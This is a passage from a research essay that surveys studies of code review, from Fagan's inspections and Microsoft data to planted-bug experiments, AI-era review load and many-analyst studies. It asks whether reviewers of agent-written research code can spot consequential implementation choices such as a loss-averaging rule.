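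*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that IBM had been using for about three years. A team of four, usually a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester, first study the material individually, using a checklist of the errors found most often in recent inspections. The team then meets for up to two hours while one member, usually the coder, talks through the work, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The moderator writes down each error, the author fixes it, and the moderator makes sure the fix is right.

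Inspection takes a lot of time. For operating-system code, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, so four people would spend about 59 person-hours on 1,000 lines before fixing any errors. He argues that inspection is still worthwhile because an error costs 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in a project as early on. On one operating-system component, inspecting the design saved a net 94 programmer-hours per 1,000 lines, and inspecting the freshly compiled code saved another 51. A third inspection, after the programmers had tested their own parts, took 20 hours more than it saved.

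Fagan's best result comes from a business program of about 4,400 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per 1,000 statements, and early testing found 8 more. The final acceptance test and six months of use revealed no others, so Fagan credits the inspections with finding 82% of all errors. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, including the meetings, against an estimate of 62. But the 82% figure includes only errors that were found. If the inspectors missed a flaw and it gave plausible output for six months, it would not be in the total. Such flaws are probably rarer in business software, where customers complain about wrong bills, than in experiments.

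Fagan also defined an error narrowly, as a condition that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from producing expected or previously specified results. The inspection team was supposed to find errors, not weigh alternative designs. He contrasted this with the walk-through, a looser meeting in which the author leads colleagues through the work and they discuss alternatives as well as errors. In his comparison, inspected code later had 38% fewer errors per 1,000 lines than code from a walk-through. He believed that a team works best with one objective at a time, so he left out the discussion of alternatives, in which someone might have questioned a defensible choice.

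Inspectors could still catch an open decision if one option was plainly wrong. Most entries in Fagan's sample error list are slips, such as a routine that runs one too few times, but one is that the design should allow for a full stop in a surname. The designer had apparently not considered such names, and any inspector could see the problem without running an experiment.

### What everyday reviews turn up

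Most teams now review code much less formally. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird describe how Microsoft reviewed code in 2012. A programmer uploaded the changed files with a short description and picked reviewers, who commented on particular lines when they had time. The team didn't have to meet, and reviewers didn't have to follow every branch of the code.

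Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing code, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. But 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Of the defect comments, 65 pointed out logic errors, most of them simple, and 6 raised high-level problems. Some interviewees complained that reviewers comment on formatting because it is easy. The comments may understate what reviewers contribute, since in 20% to 40% of cases developers also walked over to the author's desk to ask about a change.

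*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a later summary from Microsoft's tools group, gives similar figures. About 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect, and at least half concern how easy the code will be to maintain. The paper also reports that developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and that the median change waits about 24 hours for all its approvals.

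Other researchers found much the same split outside Microsoft. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, observed nine reviews at an engineering software company and collected the results of 23 reviews by students. They separated functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs, from evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand or change. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, applied nearly the same categories to more than 1,400 corrections programmers made while their code was under review. They studied corrections rather than comments because programmers ignore some comments and fix things that nobody mentioned. Their two projects were ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a package for simulating the motion of molecules.

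| Reviews | Maintainability | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering software company | 77% | 23% |
| Students | 85% | 15% |
| ConQAT, random sample of tasks | 81% | 19% |
| ConQAT, 100 most recent tasks | about 75% | about 25% |
| GROMACS | 69% | 31% |

The agreement is striking, given the differences in programming language, organisation and method. Part of the explanation is that authors at the engineering company and in the student course had tested their code before the review, so many of the functional defects were already gone.

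None of these percentages measures the share of a program's defects that reviewers find. If 15 of 100 review comments identify real defects, reviewers have found 75% of the defects in a program that had 20, but only 10% in a program that had 150. The title of the Microsoft summary therefore claims more than its numbers support. The blog Entropic Thoughts argues the opposite, citing a 2003 book by Boehm and others for the claim that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time. Mäntylä and Lassenius also quote 60%, from an article by Boehm and Basili, so the two figures may have a common origin.

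Precision is easier to estimate, because a team can check which of its findings were mistaken. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an earlier study by Siy and Votta of 130 inspection sessions, in which 22% of findings were false alarms, 60% concerned evolvability and 18% were functional defects. Precision was therefore 78% if any kind of improvement counts, and 18% if only functional defects do.

### Experiments with planted bugs

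To measure recall, researchers need to know how many errors the code contains, and the simplest way to know is to insert them deliberately. In two online experiments, developers reviewed a short piece of unfamiliar Java code without knowing the purpose of the study.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each version had one security flaw, caused by trusting whatever the user typed. In one version, the input went straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the user types database commands into an input field. In the other, the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which worked in the user's favour. Both versions also had an ordinary bug in handling an unusual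 input that the author had overlooked.

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether seeing one bug helps reviewers find others. Each of the 85 participants reviewed one of two code changes. Both changes contained two bugs of one type and one of another. About half the participants saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The matching bugs were missing checks for null (an empty value that crashes the program if the code tries to use it) in the first change and corner-case bugs in the second.

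| Planted bug | Help given | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | None | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Negative number | None | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Corner case in the holiday program | None | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| Missing null check | None | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing null check | Comment on a similar bug | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| Second corner case | None | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second corner case | Comment on a similar bug | 10 of 22 (45%) |

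The two security flaws had the same cause and similar fixes, but participants were three times as likely to find the SQL injection, which appears in textbooks, as the flaw involving a negative number. Most of those who found the SQL injection said that it was a common flaw or that they had seen it before. Reviewers had to ask what a user might type and work out what would happen to find the negative-number flaw.

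Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw. Many of the first group evidently had the knowledge to find the vulnerability and only needed a prompt to look for it. Most of the second group still saw nothing wrong, and some decided that the corner-case bug must be the vulnerability. Even with the warning, 45 of the 66 people who reviewed the version with the negative-number flaw (68%) never found it.

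Adding reviewers would help less than if each had an independent chance of spotting the negative number, because reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. If each had an independent 21% chance, two would catch it 38% of the time and five 69% of the time.

A specific example worked much better than the general warning, at least for null checks. Without an example, almost nobody looked for missing null checks, because developers usually assume that the calling code has already checked that a value exists. A comment on one missing check raised detection from 12% to 62%. For corner cases, which reviewers look for anyway, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Spadini and colleagues had worried that a comment would narrow reviewers' attention and make them miss other types of bug. They found no clear sign of this, although the groups were too small to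 rule out a moderate effect. The unrelated bug was found by 14 of the 21 participants who saw the null-check comment and 14 of the 17 who saw no comment.

These figures come from volunteers who worked alone on code they had never seen and would never have to maintain. Developers may do better if they know the project, or worse if they have many other reviews waiting. The differences between bug types are more informative than the absolute rates because participants encountered all the types under the same conditions.

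### Review of research code

The studies so far mostly concern commercial and open-source software, whose developers review code routinely. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (Malik, Carver and Eisty, 2025) summarises interviews and a survey of people who write research software, which Eisty and Carver published in 2022. The researchers, students and academic staff who took part found review useful, but they did it informally and less often than developers in industry or on open-source projects. They also said that review takes time and that authors misunderstand criticism of their code. Many people in this group have no formal training in software engineering.

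Malik and colleagues asked 61 research software engineers, who combine programming skill with knowledge of a scientific field, most of the same questions, and the answers broadly agreed with the earlier ones. The team recruited through newsletters and online groups for research software, so its respondents probably care more about good practice than most scientists who write code. Both surveys record what people do and think, so they cannot measure how many errors review catches in research code.

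A project's stated policy of reviewing code is also weak evidence that it reviews every change. Beller and colleagues considered more than 30 established open-source projects that claimed to review code, but kept only two because the others did not review every change. Many of those they excluded reviewed mainly newcomers' work.

GROMACS was one of the two that did, which makes it the best-documented example of reviewed scientific software among these studies. Almost a third of the corrections made during its reviews, about 67 across 60 tasks, affected what the program does. More than half of the tasks passed without any correction, while a single task accounted for 93 corrections of all kinds. Review evidently does catch functional problems in scientific code. But GROMACS had been in development for at least 18 years, had about 16 active developers and required at least two reviewers for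 each task. A script that one person or one agent writes for a single paper has no comparable history, team or review requirement.

The first person outside the team to read such a script may be a journal or conference reviewer, whose main job is to judge the paper. Leike estimated that a NeurIPS reviewer spends three hours on a submission. At Fagan's preparation rate, a reviewer who spent all three hours on the code would get through about 375 lines. So acceptance by a good venue is little evidence that anyone outside the team has read the line that averages the loss.

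### How these studies would count a choice

Suppose a reviewer of a training script asks why the loss is averaged within each answer instead of over all tokens. The author gives a sensible reason and the line stays as it is. A checker of implementation choices ought to ask this question, but it would count for little or nothing in the studies above. The question would be out of order in one of Fagan's inspections unless the specification named a formula. Mäntylä and Lassenius would record a false positive, because the team discussed the issue and decided that it was not a defect. Beller and colleagues counted corrections, so the question would appear only among the suggestions that led to no change, which made up 35% of suggestions in GROMACS. Some of those may have been mistaken and others good questions with good answers, but the figures don't separate the two.

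Of the categories in these schemes, the one closest to an implementation choice is Mäntylä and Lassenius's solution approach defect, where the reviewer thinks the programmer should have used another method, such as a simple array in place of a more complex structure. They note that spotting these defects depends on the reviewer's skill and experience, and that books and guides are little help. However, they placed this class under evolvability, so the alternatives in it do the same job in a tidier way. Even a large number of solution approach defects in a study therefore wouldn't show whether reviewers notice consequential choices.

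Problems with library defaults are even harder for reviewers to find. The scheme has a category for problems in supporting software, such as a program that uses the wrong version of an external library. Mäntylä and Lassenius found none in their 32 reviews, and they say a reviewer is very unlikely to detect such a problem by reading the code. A reviewer is also very unlikely to detect an averaging rule inherited from a training library this way.

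The planted-bug experiments are more relevant because they measure whether reviewers notice something that matters. They suggest that the share of bugs reviewers find depends heavily on whether they already know the pattern. Reviewers probably catch an even smaller share of consequential choices, since they can work out exactly what the averaging line does, find it reasonable and move on.

The value of a check depends on its recall as well as the hours it takes. In the worked example at the start, a checker with 50% recall spent about 28 hours and caught 2 of the 4 consequential choices, or about 14 hours for each one caught. If recall were 21%, as it was for the negative number, and nothing else changed, the check would take about 25.6 hours, because there would be fewer flagged choices to follow up. But it would catch an average of only 0.84 consequential choices, or about 30 hours for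 each one caught.

To measure this directly, researchers could take a study whose result is known to flip when one setting changes, give the code to reviewers, and ask which decisions they would want changed before they believed the conclusion. This would take more work than planting a bug, because someone would first have to run the study both ways to find out which choices affect the result.

### What review is good for

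Counting errors leaves out much of what teams want from review. All but one of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees mentioned learning. Reviewers learn how other parts of the system work, authors hear about tools and conventions they didn't know, and more than one person can maintain each piece of code. In a research group, a junior colleague can learn through review that a scoring rule can determine the result of a comparison, and then apply that lesson to studies that nobody reviews. An AI agent may not retain the lesson unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions, but the human reviewer still learns something about the experiment.

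Review may also change how people write code. One manager told Bacchelli and Bird that having to explain code to colleagues "drives a higher standard of coding", and others valued that nobody could alter the program in secret. These are opinions, and the effect is hard to measure because review comments don't record the problems that people avoided. Beller and colleagues found a hint of a similar effect. Between 10% and 22% of the corrections in their samples didn't respond to a written comment, and developers at ConQAT said that authors had nearly always made these on their own initiative. These corrections occurred only in tasks where a reviewer had also asked for something, so the request may have prompted the author to look at the code again.

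The many comments on maintainability also have practical value. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues in which programmers worked on two systems that did the same thing, one less well structured than the other. In the less well structured system, adding a feature took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. Clearer names and comments should also make choices easier to check later, since a variable name like `per_answer_mean` shows that the mean was taken per answer, while a bare `.mean()` does not. The value of these improvements depends on how long the code will be used. Mäntylä and Lassenius see little sense in looking for such problems in software that nobody will modify again, and many experiment scripts fit that description.

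Reviewers are best at finding serious errors they have learned to recognise. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, two thirds of the developers caught the SQL injection in unfamiliar code without being warned, because the flaw is well known. Fagan's checklists also helped inspectors recognise errors, by listing those found most often in recent work and their signs. An implementation choice can become well known too. Before Liu and colleagues published their analysis of the averaging rule, a reviewer had little reason to stop at the line that implements it. A reviewer who has read the analysis can find the division by answer length in any new training script in a minute or two, though finding it doesn't show whether it matters for the study at hand.

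## How size, speed and volume limit a reviewer's attention

Each developer in the planted-bug experiments had one short change to read. Reviewers at work have a queue of longer changes, and AI agents have made both the changes and the queue longer. Reviewers therefore miss some choices because they lack time rather than knowledge, and they will probably miss more as the amount of code grows.

### The size of one change

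Fagan's inspectors prepared at about 125 lines an hour, and the changes people submit today are often too long to read at that pace. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collected data on pull requests in open-source AI projects for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In the first quarter of 2024, the average reviewed pull request changed about 370 lines, which would take about three hours to read at Fagan's rate. By June 2026, the average was about 770 lines (roughly six hours) for pull requests with traces of AI use and 600 lines (roughly five hours) for the others. The counts include deleted lines and machine-generated files, which a reviewer can skim, so real reading times are shorter.

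Reviewing a single colleague's code can now take all the time a reviewer has. The median regular contributor to these projects submitted about 6,300 changed lines in the first quarter of 2024 (roughly 480 a week) and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026 (roughly 1,360 a week). At Fagan's rate, reading that code would have taken about four hours a week in 2024 and eleven in 2026. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. A reviewer with that much time has to read faster than Fagan's inspectors did, skip parts of the code or fall behind.

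Reviewers also have to remember more when a change is long. One developer told Newman and colleagues that with large reviews "you have to build all this context around what's changing". With the averaging rule, for example, the line that divides the loss may be in one file, the mask that marks real tokens in a second, and the setting that selects the rule in a third. A reviewer has to connect all three to know what the experiment does. Doubling the number of choices in a change roughly quadruples the number of pairs of choices that could interact.

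The usual remedy is to split large changes, and 18% of the survey's respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests over a certain size. Splitting lets reviewers rest between parts, but the total number of lines stays the same. It can also put the mask and the loss into separate pull requests, perhaps with separate reviewers, neither of whom sees how the two fit together. Newman and colleagues recommend tools that direct reviewers to the riskiest parts of a change but warn, citing earlier research, that directing people's attention can make them worse at finding defects on their own.

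### What reviewers say about the queue

Newman and colleagues began with 24 interviews, mostly with developers with some of the heaviest review loads in the company. They then emailed 28,130 people who had recently commented on code at the company and used 2,590 responses, about 9% of those invited. The survey ran in July and August 2026. Only people who had reviewed code professionally before AI-assisted authoring answered the questions about change over time, and most of those questions got about 240 to 320 answers each. Developers who find review a burden may have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

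Of the respondents, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before AI-assisted authoring, while 22% found it easier. The table shows how often respondents ran into particular problems and whether this happened more or less often than before.

| Problem | Occurs at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
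| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

Respondents saw no overall change in evidence of testing and thought descriptions had improved. These last two rows make the others more believable, because people who simply disliked AI-written code would probably have complained about everything. Respondents also met more authors who could not explain their changes. An agent can write a clear description of code that the human author has never read, so a good description is no longer much evidence that the author understands the work.

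Asking the author is often the quickest way to judge an implementation choice. An author who says "we average within each answer because the paper we're comparing with does" saves the reviewer a search. But one interviewee reported asking authors why they had not done something differently and being told "AI just did this and I left it like that". After an answer like that, the reviewer has to work out the alternatives alone or accept the choice.

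Reviewers can also no longer save attention by reading a reliable colleague's work less closely. One interviewee now feels that every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's code, because it is unclear how much of it the colleague wrote or checked. The evidence about process that Carlsmith described, which lets a supervisor skip most lines, has become weaker even when a familiar colleague submits the pull request.

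The extra work also tires reviewers. Of those asked, 56% said review drained them more than before, while 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% reported having less patience and focus for it, while 19% did not. "They want an approval, they don't want a review", one interviewee said of hasty reviewers and impatient authors.

Of all survey respondents, 82% had used AI for review, and most of those asked said it made their reviews better and faster. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than people who did not. The most likely explanation is that a long queue leads people to try AI tools, but the survey contains no evidence that the tools made the queue manageable.

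### Comments in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues have records of what reviewers did, but only where it left a trace. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026 across 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. Their main measure covers merged pull requests that a person had reviewed, and it counts the comments that people other than the pull request's author attached to particular lines, per thousand changed lines.

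The study counted a pull request as AI-assisted if it carried a trace of a coding tool, such as its signature or a branch name it creates. Many tools leave no trace, so AI probably wrote some of the code in the other group too. The table leaves out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, which the study treated separately. The table's last two rows come from dividing the study's monthly totals.

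| | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI-assisted | June 2026, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | 77% | 71% | 79% |
| Human comments per 1,000 changed lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Changed lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 772 | 603 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for the others. The share of pull requests that someone reviewed changed much less. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, so most of the decline per line came from pull requests getting longer. AI-assisted pull requests received as many comments each as the others, and had fewer per line only because they were longer.

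These averages are consistent with reviewers having a roughly fixed amount of attention for each pull request, however long it is. Other explanations also fit. Long changes often contain generated files or repetitive tests that need no comment. AI reviewers, whose comments are excluded from the count, may have taken over remarks about spelling and style. A person can also read every line closely without commenting, and about three quarters of the pull requests in the table's groups received no comments on specific lines.

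In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early level for AI-assisted pull requests and 52% for the others, so new projects with laxer habits don't fully explain the decline. Bodkin and colleagues use the figures to argue for comprehension audits, in which researchers have to explain their work to an independent auditor. They call comments a proxy for attention, however, and describe the decline as "suggestive".

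People reviewed about half of the pull requests that the 42 high-volume accounts merged in early 2024, but only 20% in June 2026. In repositories active throughout, the share reviewed fell only to 44%, so part of the overall drop comes from projects that joined later. Over roughly the same period, these accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 5% to 15%. Some of the accounts may do routine work that needs no reviewer, but if an unreviewed change contains a consequential choice, no human reviewer can catch it.

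Open-source projects may also differ from the private code of AI companies, where researchers can rely on agents without showing outsiders a history of review. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is only one person's habit, but it concerns research code rather than ordinary software.

### Review time in companies

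Data from a wider range of companies suggest that reviewers respond to more code by working harder. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a platform that companies use to track their engineering teams, to compare firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents. It estimates what would have happened without adoption from firms that adopted later or not at all. The August version, which covers 718 firms, reports that reviews took longer after adoption, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

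In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) gives figures from the November revision of a paper covering 655 firms. Firms that adopted agents produced 44% more lines of code and 36% more pull requests. The time from submission to approval rose by 56%. Changes waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and active review took 59% longer. Comments per change rose by 39%. Woodruff, a software developer, had earlier argued that most teams approve code unread when there is too much of it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

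This seems to contradict the open-source data, where comments per reviewed pull request fell by a quarter. The size of the changes may explain part of the difference. If lines rose by 44% and pull requests by 36%, the average pull request in these firms grew by about 6%, while in the open-source projects it grew by 65% to 110%. People may review more carefully when they receive more changes of the usual size, but less carefully per line when each change doubles in length. The studies also differ in design. Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of adopting agents, whereas Bodkin and colleagues compare two dates more than two years apart, without a comparison group of projects unaffected by AI.

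A review can take longer without reviewers reading more, because a change sent back to its author stays open during the repair. Elapsed time therefore rises with the number of revisions. More revisions do suggest that reviewers are finding problems, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. Woodruff takes this as a sign that review still works under heavy load, but cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

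For research code, steady bug reports are weaker reassurance, because a scoring rule that favours the wrong training method draws no complaints.

Chen and Stratton's estimates also suggest that delegation shifts labour from coding to review. They estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 23% and labour spent on review rose by 43%, while the number of completed tasks rose by about 14%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) similarly found that AI tools, up to autonomous agents, cumulatively raised saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to the work that still needs people, which includes review.

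A company can't easily remove this limit by hiring more reviewers. In 83% of the reviews that Chen and Stratton observed, the reviewer already knew the code. Nobody already knows an experiment script that an agent wrote overnight, so whoever reviews it must first learn how it works.

### Rare choices among more lines

Volume matters most for problems that are rare and easy to overlook. Suppose an agent's output triples from the 200 choices in the earlier worked example to 600, and 2% are still consequential. There are then 12 consequential choices instead of 4. A reviewer who still has 100 minutes and spends half a minute on each choice can read only 200, and flags two of the four consequential ones in that set. The reviewer is as careful as before and finds as many problems, but 10 consequential choices now go unflagged instead of 2, and recall falls from 50% to 17%.

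The reviewer could instead spend ten seconds on each of the 600. That would be better only if a ten-second look caught more than a third of what a thirty-second look catches. That might be true of a familiar flaw such as SQL injection, but probably not of the averaging rule.

Choosing what to read first is a better use of scarce time. Of the survey respondents asked about ways of managing attention, 57% said they did this within a pull request. Setting priorities works when people can tell where the risk is. For example, a team that knows its scoring program determines the result can read that file slowly and skim the code that draws the charts. But this won't help the team check a default setting in a library that nobody thought to open.

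The effect of leaving fewer comments depends on which kinds reviewers cut. In early 2024, reviewers in the open-source projects left one comment for about every 250 changed lines. By June 2026, they left one for every 700 lines of AI-assisted changes and every 550 lines of other changes. In Bacchelli and Bird's sample from Microsoft, only 14% of comments concerned defects. If the share was similar in these projects, the whole decline could have come from comments about other subjects. If reviewers cut every kind of comment by the same proportion, comments about defects fell from one in about 1,800 lines to one in 5,000 for AI-assisted changes and one in 3,900 for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues did not sort the comments by subject, so their data fit both possibilities.

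### A shift towards design and intent

Reviewers may be leaving fewer comments per line because they have stopped writing remarks that were never worth much. The survey by Newman and colleagues gives some support to this more hopeful explanation. Asked whether their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed. Several interviewees welcomed the shift, because automated checks had dealt with small problems and left them free to think about larger ones. The survey also found that 38% of those asked held back comments on minor issues.

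But respondents were also more likely to say that their reviews had become less thorough than they wanted, and Newman and colleagues conclude that the load forces some of the shift. Reviewers who look only at the design because they lack time for the rest would also agree that their reviewing had moved to a higher level, so the survey question doesn't distinguish them from reviewers who chose the change.

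Even deliberately shifting a reviewer's attention to intent would help with some implementation choices more than others. A reviewer thinking about intent is more likely to ask whether an experiment compares the right methods, and so to discover that the agent tuned the new method 40 times and the baseline once. One interviewee often finds unrequested additions in AI-written code and asks the author "do we mean to do that?", and the answer is often no. Someone reviewing implementation choices should ask the same question about any unexplained decision.

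Reviewers also have more of these decisions to settle. Of the respondents, 44% agreed that authors now discuss design with them less before submitting a change, while 20% disagreed. Some interviewees said that agents make it quick to build a prototype and discuss it afterwards. As a result, decisions that an author and reviewer might once have discussed beforehand are already in the code, among hundreds of others, when the reviewer first sees them.

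Reviewers would check the averaging rule less carefully under this division of labour, because a single line of arithmetic looks like the kind of detail they now leave to tools. A reviewer has to know how the line affects training to recognise that it deserves the attention usually given to design.

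## Whether judging a choice takes the expertise needed to make it

A reviewer who reaches the averaging line may not know the codebase (which file holds the line and which setting selects the rule), the method (what dividing by answer length does to training), or the alternatives (that other teams average over all tokens, and how the results tend to differ). A researcher who chose the rule deliberately probably knew all three, but one who accepted a library's default may have known none of them.

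Researchers who study code review have measured how much knowing the codebase helps. The best evidence on the other two kinds of expertise comes from experiments outside software, in which many teams of scientists analyse the same data.

### Familiarity with the code

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) used a classifier to sort about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects into useful and not useful. They trained it on comments that seven developers had rated on their own code, plus 844 more that the researchers labelled by hand. The classifier relied mainly on whether the code's author later changed the code at or next to the line commented on. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65% to 71% among people who had reviewed the file before. That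 share kept rising up to about five earlier reviews, then levelled off between 70% and 80%.

Having edited the file made less difference. It raised the useful share from 60% to 71% in the search engine Bing but only from 62% to 63% in the mail server Exchange, and people who had edited a file ten times did no better than people who had edited it once. Reviewers from other teams were as useful as the author's own teammates. Reviewers therefore seem to become familiar with a file quickly, and they can gain much of that familiarity without writing the code. This is encouraging for someone who supervises agents in a long-lived codebase, but it's little help with a one-off experiment script, which every reviewer opens for the first time.

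This measure of usefulness also undervalues the questions that a checker of implementation choices ought to ask. The developers did not count a question as useful if the reviewer asked it only to understand the code, and words such as "why" and "how" were more common in comments classed as not useful. Bosu and colleagues suggest that newcomers score badly partly because they ask such questions. But "why do we average within each answer?" is one of these questions, and a newcomer may be more likely to ask it than someone who has already approved the file five times.

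Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, counted missed bugs by tracing bug fixes at Mozilla back to the changes that had introduced the faulty lines, and then to the reviewers who had approved those changes. Of 28,127 reviews, 54% had let through a change that later needed a fix. Reviewers who had completed more reviews overall missed fewer bugs, but experience with the particular module showed no separate benefit. In two of the four datasets, it overlapped too much with other measures to isolate its effect. In the third it added nothing, and in the fourth it went with slightly more missed bugs. The models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation in whether reviewers caught bugs.

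### One question, 29 analyses

In a many-analyst study, the organisers give the same data and the same question to many teams, who work independently. Any differences between their answers must come from how they analysed the data. The organisers often also ask the teams to rate one another's methods, which tests whether experts can tell from a description which analyses will produce unusual results.

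In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams received records of 2,053 players from the top leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, covering every referee each player had met in his career. The organisers expressed each team's answer as an odds ratio, where 1 means no relationship. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest.

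The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. That range overstates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates had very wide margins of error and 26 of the 29 lay between 0.89 and 1.48. Even so, someone who commissioned only one of these analyses would have had nearly a one in three chance of being told that there was no clear effect.

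The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other variables an analysis takes into account, such as a player's position. Two teams that each used two covariates described their methods in almost the same words, as Bayesian logistic regressions, but one obtained an odds ratio of 0.96 and the other 1.31.

The analysts rated one another twice. In the first round, they read summaries of other teams' methods with the results removed, and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each method suited the question. Each team received ratings from about five others. The analyses that never scored below 4 had a median odds ratio of 1.31, against 1.28 for the rest. Their typical distance from their median was 0.15, against 0.12 for the rest, so the highly rated analyses agreed with each other no more closely than the others did.

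For the second round, the organisers listed seven statistical concerns from the earlier discussion, such as leaving out too many cases or failing to account for the number of games played. Two or three analysts who knew the technique then checked each analysis against the list. They were much more confident in analyses with fewer unresolved concerns. But neither the number of unresolved concerns nor the analysts' confidence was noticeably correlated with the odds ratio (0.06 and −0.03). This second test is weaker than the first because poor analyses that erred in opposite directions would cancel out in a correlation, and 29 analyses are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

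These raters were unusually well prepared as checkers because they knew the data, had just answered the same question and had made the same kinds of choices themselves. More training did not bring the answers closer together either. Silberzahn and colleagues found that estimates varied about as much among the nine teams with the strongest statistical backgrounds as among the other twenty.

### Larger studies

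Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models with numerical results. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest could not be distinguished from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, for a total of 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12. They could revise their models after seeing everyone else's results, but none did.

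Part of the spread comes from how loosely the organisers worded the question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, since the data contained two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on subjects from pensions to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate the common situation where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Research plans for agents often leave the same gap. If a plan mentions "support for social policies", whoever decides to measure it by attitudes to housing has made an implementation choice. Silberzahn and colleagues report that results are more dispersed in a follow-up to their own study, where analysts also decide how to measure each concept, and that some teams have found significant effects in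 opposite directions.

Breznau and colleagues catalogued the decisions behind every model and tried to work out which had produced the differences. The decisions they identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained even less. They write that many decisions are "so minute that they often do not even register as decisions". A reviewer is unlikely to question a decision that its author didn't know about.

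Each participant in this study also ranked rough descriptions of four or five other teams' models by quality. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared those rankings with the teams' views on immigration policy. On a standardised scale, teams with moderate views scored 0.35 on average, teams that wanted tougher immigration laws 0.03, and teams that wanted looser ones −0.33. Borjas and Breznau take this as a sign that peers recognised designs likely to produce outlying results. In an earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, they add that lower-rated models helped produce the differences between the teams with the strongest views.

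This is the best evidence among these studies that experts can spot an unusual analysis from a description, but the scores do not match the results very well. Teams that favoured tougher laws received better scores than teams that favoured looser laws, even though their estimates were about twice as far from the moderates' estimates after adjustment for the teams' backgrounds. The comparison is rough because only nine teams favoured tougher laws.

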